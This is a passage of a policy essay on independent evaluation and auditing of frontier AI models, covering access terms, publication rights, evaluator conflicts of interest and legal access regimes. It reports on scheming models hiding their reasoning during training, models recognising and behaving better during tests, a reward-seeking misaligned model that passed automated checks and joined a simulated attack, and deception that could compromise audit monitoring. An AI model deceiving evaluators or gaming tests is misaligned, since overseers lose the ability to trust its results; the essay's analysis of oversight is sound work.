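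The controls also take time and money to set up. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to developers, so a company could refuse access on the grounds that it has not built a secure environment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for "technical infeasibility", among other reasons. Technical obstacles can be real, but the developer can often remove them.

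### Evaluators who work for rival companies

An evaluator who embeds at OpenAI this year might test an Anthropic model next year or take a job at Anthropic. Even an honest person may find it hard to separate general skill from OpenAI's secrets. A cooling-off period, during which someone with access to sensitive work cannot move to a competitor, would let some of that knowledge go out of date. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for such periods and for disclosure of conflicts of interest.

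Hurel and colleagues list non-compete clauses but don't discuss cooling-off periods, and the right length for one is unclear. Restricting only named individuals seems enough in most cases, because the evaluator could send different people to the next company. Barring the whole organisation would deprive other companies of its experience. Enforcement could also be difficult, because California, where several of these companies are headquartered, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job with a competitor.

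For the same reason, AI companies already accept this risk from their own researchers, who often know more than an evaluator would learn in a few months. A handful of evaluators adds to the risk, but probably not by much. Whether companies should approve what evaluators publish is a separate question.

### Dangerous findings, customer data and legal advice

Publishing too early can cause the harm an evaluation is meant to prevent. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, a full description would help attackers until the company fixes the problem. Hurel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, already common in cybersecurity, in which researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it. They would also require evaluators to tell the company about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

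This justifies a delay with an end date. If the company could delay publication until it had fixed the flaw, it would have something close to a right of approval, because it decides how quickly to fix the flaw. If a flaw has no quick fix, the company could redact the method of attack for longer. The evaluator could still report that the safeguards failed, how often they failed and what the consequences could be. The same attack may also work on other companies' models, so those companies need a warning too, and one company's control over the report doesn't ensure that they get it.

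Customer data needs different treatment because people and businesses put private information into AI products, and evaluators' reports almost never need to identify them. OpenAI's contract excerpts list information about customers as confidential, and Anthropic withholds customer data from METR's embedded staff. Removing names and other identifying details would partly address the concern, but long conversations can identify someone even without a name.

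Without customer records, evaluators may miss misbehaviour that appears only in real use. They can instead study how the company's own employees use its models, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. Company staff could also run an evaluator's searches on customer records and share only the totals, but the evaluator would then have to trust the company's count.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, showing those communications to an outsider, even in a secure room, can forfeit the protection, and the other side in a lawsuit may then be able to obtain them. A company therefore has good reason to keep its lawyers' advice from evaluators altogether.

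However, legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Records of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face do not become privileged because a lawyer has read them. A company could still ask its lawyers to investigate an incident and then withhold their analysis, but evaluators could reach their own conclusions if they had the original records and could interview the staff involved.

### Too few evaluators and immature methods

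The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Few experts know both a field such as biology and how to draw out a model's abilities. Without technical standards, results from different assessors are hard to compare. Some tests need computing infrastructure that is rare outside the largest companies. OpenAI says this is why it asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss rather than repeat them.

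Evaluators also admit to weaknesses. Mother Jones reports that the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these admissions come from the investigators themselves. They had only six days on site, so some of the weakness may have come from the terms of access rather than their methods.

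Because evaluation methods are immature, evaluators have reason to publish them, state their limits and let the company respond. That immaturity is a poor reason to require the company's approval, because its internal tests rely on much of the same science. The Forum says that agreement between independent teams using different methods strengthens confidence in a result. A company that admits only evaluators whose methods it already accepts would lose some of that benefit.

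The shortage of qualified evaluators justifies vetting them and giving priority to the most dangerous models. But evaluators learn to test unreleased models partly by testing them, so restricting access prolongs the shortage. If the company alone judges who is qualified, it can turn away a critic by citing a lack of expertise. The shortage is a stronger argument against a sudden, broad mandate, which could draw in lenient firms.

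### Delay and premature laws

If a company releases a major model every three months and lets evaluators start only once the model is finished, a 20-business-day review would take up nearly a third of each cycle. Outside tests also use computing power and staff, and a company that waits for them may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

Starting assessments earlier would avoid much of the delay. Under OpenAI's September proposal, several assessments would run in parallel during training, evaluation and deployment, some of them for weeks or months. A final check would still be needed because the model may change before release. The companies' fear of losing ground to rivals is partly an argument for a common rule, since a mandate would slow every competitor it covers, not just the careful company that volunteers for review.

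Another objection is that a premature mandate would write poor methods into law. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. A law that had required such tests would now commit scarce evaluators to a method poorly suited to agents. Contracts can change faster than laws. In ten months, OpenAI went from requiring written approval to proposing that companies request redactions, without being legally required to. The US administration also favoured self-policing in September 2026, when it backed the voluntary White House Accord. But a company can withdraw voluntary terms as quickly as it can adopt them.

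A law could require access without prescribing particular tests, but legislators would still have to decide how precisely to define that access. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU code promises evaluators "sufficient" access and that the meaning of "sufficient" remains ambiguous. A precise definition may become outdated, but a vague one lets the company decide how much access is enough.

Reporting requirements should stay useful for longer than requirements to use particular tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments increasingly need to disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Readers would need these facts whatever tests the evaluators used.

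In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" (Lehane, 2026). Given his role, this is a statement of company policy, and OpenAI does not argue for waiting until methods mature. But safety requirements need not give outsiders a right of access, and a company can support regulation while still wanting to choose who tests its models.

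## The evaluators' case for common minimum terms

Evaluators can improve their position without waiting for a law if they all refuse to work below certain minimum terms. A company could then no longer use one evaluator's weak offer against another. The autumn of 2026 was a good time to try this, because AI companies had just publicly pledged in the White House Accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or how they would report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies without uniform rules.

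### How a common floor works

Common minimum terms strengthen evaluators because the company can no longer turn to a more lenient rival. In the earlier bargaining example, such a rival cut the strict evaluator's share from 2 to 0.5, and the share returns to 2 if the rival insists on the same terms. The company can still release its model without any review, so even a perfect agreement among evaluators would give them less bargaining power than a well-designed law would.

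Common minimum terms have to cover everything the two sides bargain over. If they protected only the right to publish, a company could grant that right and then shorten the test or restrict access to its staff, leaving the evaluator with little to report.

Common terms also save both sides from drafting each agreement from scratch, and customers can more easily compare reviews that follow the same rules.

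Apollo Research also argues that outside evaluators could offer expertise in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. A developer knows more about its own training runs than any outsider could, but product development teaches its staff little about scheming. An evaluator could gather specialists and spread their work across several developers. Apollo Research thinks this can work only if outside assessment of training runs becomes the norm, because an arrangement with one company would not support such a team.

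### What evaluators have asked for

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

The AI Evaluator Forum made broader demands in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the open letter of 18 September 2026 that criticised evaluators' other business with AI companies. The letter calls on every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree with each other or with company staff. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

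*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) turns similar demands into more detailed contract terms. Jacob Charnock also led the study of access levels described earlier. The table compares the two sets of terms.

| Matter | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with private conversations with relevant staff | Equal to that of comparable risk staff or senior alignment researchers; the company must give the evaluator specific reasons for any refusal |
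| Duration | No set length | Continuous, with periodic reviews only as a stopgap |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | A detailed report at least every quarter, stating whether any redactions affect the conclusions |
| Conflicts of interest | No company ownership, other significant business or payment that depends on the findings | Much the same, with possible rotation of evaluators and cooling-off periods |
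| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | A contractual safe harbour for agreed work, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Unresolved dangers | Direct contact with the company's board | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organisation, co-wrote the paper and signed the letter, and the paper cites the letter for its minimum conditions on independence. Because the two documents are linked, their agreement doesn't show that evaluators in general would accept these terms.

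Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be continuously present at the company. If the company instead decides when each review happens, it may invite evaluators when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare documents and rehearse answers. Unannounced visits would show normal conditions, though the company might struggle to arrange secure access at short notice. Evaluators who are always there avoid most of these problems and can check whether the company's fixes worked. But they may grow too close to the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues from outside the company periodically review their findings.

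The letter's redaction rules resemble those that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered, but differ in important details. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei would let a company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The letter allows redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. "Commercially sensitive" could cover much more than critical intellectual property. But the letter has no explicit exception for legal advice, which companies have good reason to protect.

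In October 2026, METR made its own proposal for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, METR said that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. METR therefore wants evaluators to be able to run experiments inside the company as well as read its records. But because METR said "ideally", this is a goal rather than a condition for taking the work.

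Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo calls these principles a minimal starting point. This approach gives evaluators specific claims to test, but, as with OpenAI's safety cases, a company could leave out its weakest area unless evaluators had a say in which claims it makes.

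Private interviews are useful only if staff feel free to speak. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The letter asks for protection for evaluators but not for the employees who talk to them, so evaluators could have every right it asks for and still get guarded answers.

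### Why access has to start during training

Much of the demand for deeper access rests on Apollo Research's argument that tests of a finished model can miss risks that arise earlier. As Charnock and colleagues explain it, signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model may stop writing out the relevant reasoning or learn to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the final version might then see no sign of behaviour that was visible halfway through training.

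There is some evidence for the first part of this argument, that such tendencies can grow quickly during training. While OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. But these figures aren't evidence for the second part, that a tendency can later become invisible while still affecting what the model does.

Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus", a misaligned model that seeks rewards in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it strongly tended to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This shows that a dangerous model can pass a company's standard tests. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need access during training, because the simulated attack revealed the problem without such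 access. Better tests of finished models might catch some of what worries Apollo Research.

A test of the finished model can't show why a tendency developed or which training data caused it. If the company keeps a model for internal use, an outside test may also never happen, because release is usually what prompts one. To cover these cases, evaluators want intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a sample of the tasks the company trained it on.

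Apollo Research argues that this access need not burden the company much. Evaluators can work while training continues, and training data is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a small sample reveals little. In early pilots, the company could run the evaluator's tests on its checkpoints itself, although the evaluator would have to trust the company to run them properly.

Without common terms, a company that wanted to avoid such checks could hire an evaluator that accepts only the finished model.

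### Would evaluators keep to the terms?

So far, the common minimum terms are more of an appeal than an agreement. The letter includes no promise to refuse work on worse terms. Everyone signed it in a personal capacity, so it doesn't bind their organisations.

Even a firm agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose two evaluators compete for each review, and the company picks one at random. A review on the agreed terms is worth 100 to the evaluator that gets it, so each can expect 50. If one evaluator accepts weaker terms worth only 80, it gets the next review for certain. The other then matches those terms, and each can expect 40 from every later review. By undercutting, the first evaluator gains 30 on one review and loses 10 on each review after that.

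In this example, an evaluator does better by keeping to the terms only if it values each future review at 75% or more of the one before it. With four evaluators, the threshold is about 92%, because each has a smaller chance of getting the work at the agreed terms. These numbers are only illustrative, but agreement seems to get harder as more evaluators enter the market. An organisation that might run out of money within a year has particular reason to value the next contract over later ones.

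Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend financially on the AI companies they evaluate. Some of their staff may also hold AI company shares they can't yet sell, or hope to work for an AI company later. An organisation could therefore support the common terms while some of its staff have reasons to keep a good relationship with a company.

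Evaluators have less reason to undercut each other when there is more work than they can do. An evaluator that is fully booked at a price of 100 gains nothing by offering to work for 80. This was probably close to the situation in autumn 2026, when companies suddenly wanted help from a handful of small groups. The letter's demand for several evaluators at each company would also help, since an evaluator that kept to the terms could still get some of the work.

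Events that autumn give mixed evidence on whether the minimum terms held. The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had moved past that demand. Evaluators may have won this concession by holding out together, but the companies were also under heavy public pressure, and both had already publicly endorsed editorial independence.

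The minimum terms were harder to secure in OpenAI's agreements of November 2026. Under the letter's terms, evaluators would get access equal to that of senior staff. Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter two months earlier, but Mother Jones reports that Transluce accepted access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. METR accepted a narrower assessment than it had proposed in October. The terms on publication were closer to the letter's, at least for Apollo Research, whose agreement doesn't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

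None of these evaluators broke a promise, and a limited pilot may lead to better terms later. But the agreements show how evaluators who each prefer a restricted test to none can accept less than their own minimum, even if they would all have got more by refusing together.

### Companies can hire outside the group

A consultancy outside the group can accept the work on any terms. Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator while the two companies were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

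New firms have the least power to refuse weak terms, such as Anthropic's right to approve their reports. Common minimum terms might help them, because they could point to a published standard instead of making a special demand. But a consultancy that does other work for the same AI company would have to give up that work to meet the letter's conditions, and might prefer to stay outside the group.

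Evaluators can't keep consultancies out of the market, so their best hope is to make weaker reviews less valuable to AI companies. If insurers, business customers and governments accepted only reviews that met AEF-1 or a similar standard, a consultancy's approval would be worth little unless its review met the standard. The minimum terms would then protect evaluators even if some firms never adopted them. This works only if insurers, customers and governments care about the standard and it is strict enough to deserve their trust.

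Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is not strict enough. He imagines an evaluator who used to work at his sister's AI company and whose organisation gets its money from a charity run by the company's first investor. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

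These would be serious gaps, and the Forum could close most of them with stricter rules on disclosure and recent employment. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured. Gaps in a standard don't prove that, since an evaluator with a conflict of interest may still report honestly. But the rules matter because a buyer can't tell whether an evaluator was honest.

### Whether disclosing limits deters companies

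The right to disclose limits is one of the easier terms for a company to accept, because it doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets.

In principle, the right could discourage unreasonable refusals. Suppose an evaluator reports that it could not rule out deception because the company withheld its training records. Readers may suspect the records contain something bad, and a competitor that handed over similar records can point to the difference. A company with nothing to hide would then have a reason to provide them.

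The strength of this effect depends on how much the evaluator may say. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. If they could say nothing more, removing ten damaging pages would look no worse than removing one, and a company that had decided to redact something would have little reason not to redact more. If evaluators also have the right to explain how the redactions affect the conclusions, each further redaction makes the company look worse. Charnock and colleagues recommend this right, and OpenAI granted it to Apollo Research.

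METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which the Forum cites as an early use of AEF-1, shows how incomplete such disclosure can be. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers knew something was missing but couldn't always tell where. An evaluator also can't disclose that a company withheld a document if it never learned the document existed.

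So far, the evidence that disclosure informs readers is stronger than the evidence that it deters companies. In November 2026, OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and Apollo Research published the grounds on which OpenAI could withhold information. Critics used both disclosures against OpenAI, which had evidently decided it could tolerate the criticism. Disclosure may have prevented worse terms that nobody outside the talks knows about, but it didn't get evaluators the access they wanted.

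Evaluators may also hesitate to use the right if they fear losing access to the next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this problem, and the letter's protection against retaliation addresses it only partly, because it includes no right to be invited back. A common rule could help by making disclosure a duty. If every evaluator had to list all refusals and redactions in a standard form, a company would have less reason to blame any one of them for doing so.

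### Agreements among competitors

An agreement strong enough to prevent undercutting could raise problems under competition law. Evaluators compete for some of the same work, and the United States and the European Union restrict agreements between competitors about the terms they will offer customers. Nonprofits are not automatically exempt from these rules.

The legal risk would depend on what evaluators agreed to. A published standard that each organisation adopts independently seems relatively safe. A joint refusal to work for any company that rejects the standard would be easier to challenge, and an agreement on fees would be riskier still. Evaluators could argue that minimum terms on access and editorial control benefit the people who depend on their reviews by making those reviews more reliable, but a court might disagree.

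The September letter largely avoids this problem because it is a public appeal by individuals who have not agreed to refuse any work. For the same reason, it can't stop an evaluator from accepting weaker terms. If a government wrote the minimum terms into law, evaluators would not need to hold one another to them.

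## The case for a legal right of access

Evaluators can agree on minimum terms among themselves, but companies can reject those terms and release a model without any review. A legal right of access would take that choice away. Its supporters argue that a company should not decide who checks its safety claims, because it could keep out the people most likely to find fault.

The argument for a legal right of access predates the current dispute. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit and inspection schemes in fields such as company accounts, nursing homes and children's products. All of them gave auditors a way to get non-public information. Outsiders who studied AI products had no right to such information, and some companies tried to stop them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements,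 and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

Those researchers could at least collect data from a public product. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model, so the argument is stronger for frontier AI than for most of the systems Raji and colleagues discuss.

They also warn that an audit can be independent in name only. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled public communication about it. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. When a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little duty to act on the findings, the audit may be no different from a self-assessment. A law that guaranteed only entry could produce many audits like this.

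### How deep the right should go

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* draws on that paper to argue that an evaluator with full control over the design of a test can still be unable to examine many safety properties through black-box access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an evaluator that now wants deeper access, co-authored the 2024 paper.

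*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get. The company reveals little because the auditor sees only outputs, and the auditor can test the system on situations that have not yet arisen. The method also works however the model is built, which would help a law stay useful as the technology changes. The paper adds that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is doubtful for models that recognise tests and behave better during them.

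Black-box access can be a sensible minimum and still be too little for a rigorous audit, so legislators have to decide how much more to require. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which rank audits by how much readers can rely on their conclusions. They also estimate costs but call those estimates very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Length and estimated cost | Access | What the audit can miss |
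|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety cases, decision records and some training data; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
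| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools themselves |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Level 3 access, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, it gathers its own evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. A law that took effect in 2026 could therefore require only audits that a company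 determined to deceive its auditor would probably pass, though it could schedule a higher level for later.

Level 3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay. METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic appears to meet that condition, since METR takes no payment for risk assessments. The arrangement falls short on access because Anthropic does not allow access to its model architecture.

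If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as accounting standards already provide. A law could go further and treat an unjustified refusal as a failed audit.

### What each proposal would secure

Four main proposals would turn this argument into law. The table shows how far each would settle the four matters that evaluators and companies now negotiate.

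| Proposal | Entry | Depth | Publication | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to commission an audit | Secured for some auditor, whom the company chooses | Negotiable unless the law sets a level | Negotiable unless the law requires a public report | Audits recur, but the company can change auditor |
| Licensed verification organisations, with a fund that assigns them | Secured if review is mandatory | An arbitrator settles disputes | A public summary, but not the full report | The company can't exclude a critic, but the critic must win each assignment |
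| Public authority or its appointed experts | Secured by legal powers | Secured as far as those powers reach | The authority decides | Depends on budgets and politics |
| Safe harbour | Released models only | Whatever the public product allows | Protected if the researcher follows disclosure rules | Protected against suspension, but not against withdrawal of the product |

### A duty to commission an outside audit

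Under the first proposal, the law specifies which companies need an audit, how often, and what the auditor must check. Each company chooses and contracts with an auditor that meets the law's requirements for competence and independence. The auditor reports to the company and, if the law requires it, to a regulator or the public. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement of this kind in July 2026.

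Under this duty, a company could still hire the lenient rival from the earlier bargaining example. If it disliked one year's report, it could comply the next year by hiring someone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to limit such shopping around, along with cooling-off periods and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit.

Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries typically set the threshold at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist whose only clients were five frontier companies paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need a higher threshold or clients outside frontier AI. A consultancy could meet the limit easily, but it might also sell the same company other services, which Brundage and colleagues would restrict.

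The law also has to give the auditor specific requirements to audit against. Existing rules mostly require companies to have safety policies without saying what the policies must achieve, so a company could pass by following a weak one. General standards offer limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrower systems. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. For a frontier model, an auditor might ask whether the company tested the release version with its safeguards removed before the release date.

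The main objection to this proposal is that there are too few auditors. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading lab's model releases at about two months. Five companies at that pace would release 30 models a year. If every release needed an audit that occupied one team for two months, five teams would have to work without a break. If audits took six months, 15 teams would be needed. With too few teams available, companies might turn to any firm that could meet the deadline.

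A law could reduce auditors' workload by requiring an annual audit of each company rather than an audit of every model. Five six-month audits a year would occupy only two or three teams. At the estimated price for level 2, they would cost at least $5 million in total, which is very little for these companies. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to fill some of the gap. Because an annual audit could miss a dangerous model released a month later, Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

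Governments could also start by requiring audits only of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. This would give auditors time to hire and train staff before a wider mandate, but it would not cover companies that don't sell to the government.

### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems against set standards. A licence alone gives it no right to enter a company. Kalkar and colleagues therefore combine licensing with a compulsory fund and a way to settle disputes over access:

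1. A designation body licenses each organisation for a defined kind of work. A licence to evaluate classroom tutors would not automatically cover cyber capabilities.
2. Organisations bid for a review by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system and the evidence they need.
3. A separate fund administrator collects fees from the AI companies and assigns the work. It compares prices only among bids that are good enough. The company can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but can't choose a replacement.
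4. The designation body checks whether requests for information are proportionate. If the company objects to one, it has to propose an alternative. An arbitrator makes a binding decision if the two sides can't agree.
5. The evaluator reports its findings, the company responds and fixes any faults, and the evaluator tests the fixes. A separate panel of evaluators examines disputed findings.

The fund shifts bargaining power more than the licence does, because it stops the company from choosing a lenient rival. In the earlier example, assigning the evaluator raised the evaluator's share from 0.5 to 5. That result also depends on the company being required to undergo review. California's September 2026 law creates a licence but does not require companies to use licensed organisations.

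The proposal gives evaluators less on publication. The company and the designation body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limits. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for public findings and evidence, so a strict evaluator might see this as a step back. However, "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

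Licensing could also help well-funded incumbents capture the market. A large consultancy can pay for certified staff, security checks and periodic reviews more easily than a group of ten researchers can. Once established, the consultancy could press for standards that suit its own methods, and AI companies might support them if those methods were undemanding. Small specialists could capture the system too. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that these specialists' close ties to company staff could produce an ideological "monoculture".

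In reply, they propose scaling some requirements to an organisation's size, giving grants to new entrants, and rotating work among qualified bidders. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would govern the fund. The designation body would inspect a sample of completed reviews, and the results would affect future assignments. Brundage and colleagues would also give people from outside both industries significant representation on the board of any body that oversees auditors.

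In principle, these safeguards answer much of the objection. But as Kalkar and colleagues concede, many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. If legislators created the licence first and postponed the fund, they would raise the cost of entering the market while still letting companies choose who reviews them.

Legal rewards for passing could make that problem worse. Some proposals would protect a company from certain lawsuits if it submits to an audit. This would give the company another reason to want an easy pass and make a lenient evaluator's approval more valuable. Brundage and colleagues warn that exchanging a broad liability shield for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

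### Evaluation by a public authority

A legislature could instead give a public body the power to examine frontier companies. The body would choose a company or model to examine, order the company to provide access, and use its own staff or outside experts to run the tests. If the law allowed, it could then require changes. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums of understanding, not a power to compel access.

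Four of the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared work roughly like this, with a regulator selecting and paying public inspectors. Under one, every nursing home receives recurring inspections. The other three, which cover clinical trials, drugs already on the market and disclosures by aviation whistleblowers, use complaints or signs of risk to decide where to inspect. An AI authority with few staff would probably have to do the same, although complaints come too late for a danger that nobody outside the company has seen.

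An authority can use experts it doesn't employ. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person", an independent expert, to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert. For AI, letting the company appoint the expert would give it back much of its control. An authority could also keep inspectors on site, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions.

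Giving a public authority the power to require access would be the firmest guarantee that evaluators get access and that it is deep enough. But this would mainly strengthen the authority. Private evaluators would benefit only when the authority appointed them, and they would then depend on the government's goodwill instead of the company's. The authority might also have its own reasons to keep a finding secret, such as national security.

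Companies can object that such an authority would have access to every leading developer's secrets, so one stolen login or corrupt official could expose several companies at once. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the concern that information could pass between rivals that share auditors, and the same concern applies to shared public inspectors.

The authority could reduce this risk by assigning a separate team to each company and testing models where they are, without keeping copies. In mergers, "clean teams" already examine confidential information while staying out of decisions where that information could create a conflict. A secure testing environment could also stop the company from watching the tests and training its models to pass them. OpenMined's PySyft software has supported such evaluations with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were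 not in commercial use. Until the technology works at full scale, on-site inspection by vetted staff seems more practical.

Security is easier to fix than a lack of expertise. The US standards agency NIST tested face recognition systems for years before it measured differences between demographic groups, and according to Raji and colleagues, it did so only after Gender Shades, an outside audit. NIST then found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as those of white men. An authority with strong powers can still ask the wrong questions, so it would benefit from also letting outsiders investigate questions they choose themselves.

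### A safe harbour for testing released models

A safe harbour would protect those outsiders without requiring a licence or an appointment. Longpre and colleagues called for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* notes. The March 2024 open letter asked companies to offer this protection voluntarily, but a law could require it.

In the version that Brundage and colleagues recommend, a researcher tests the released product under published rules, reports any dangerous flaw through the proper channel, and avoids taking or misusing sensitive information. In return, the company may not sue the researcher or suspend the account for that work. The researcher needs both protections, because with only one they could still lose the account or face a claim for damages.

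If a company and a researcher disagree about whether the researcher followed the rules, someone has to decide afterwards. A university with lawyers can accept that uncertainty, but a student may not take the risk. Clear rules and a quick way to appeal a suspension would help. Companies could offer much of this protection now by publishing explicit permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

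A safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models or remove the safeguards on released ones. If those safeguards block every question about cyberattacks, a researcher keeps their account but learns little about what the model could do without them. A safe harbour mostly helps with publication, because researchers who never needed the company's invitation can publish a harsh report without worrying about losing future invitations.

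The objection to legal protection is that it could leave nobody liable for harm. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, or a careless tester could release a dangerous method and plead good faith. Protecting professional auditors raises a similar problem. If an auditor who can't be sued wrongly approves a model, and the company uses that approval as its defence, the people the model harms may be unable to claim compensation from either.

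But exposing auditors to unlimited claims has drawbacks too. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and their fees are small compared with the damage a frontier model could cause. Brundage and colleagues expect some to refuse to audit the riskiest models, where an outside check is most valuable. An auditor might also fear that the company itself would sue if an honest report lowered its share price.

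Their answer is a conditional safe harbour instead of blanket immunity. A sensible rule would stop developers from suing over honest findings but leave them liable for harm their models cause. It would not protect anyone who broke the testing rules, and auditors who did careless work could still lose their accreditation.

### Evaluators outside rich countries

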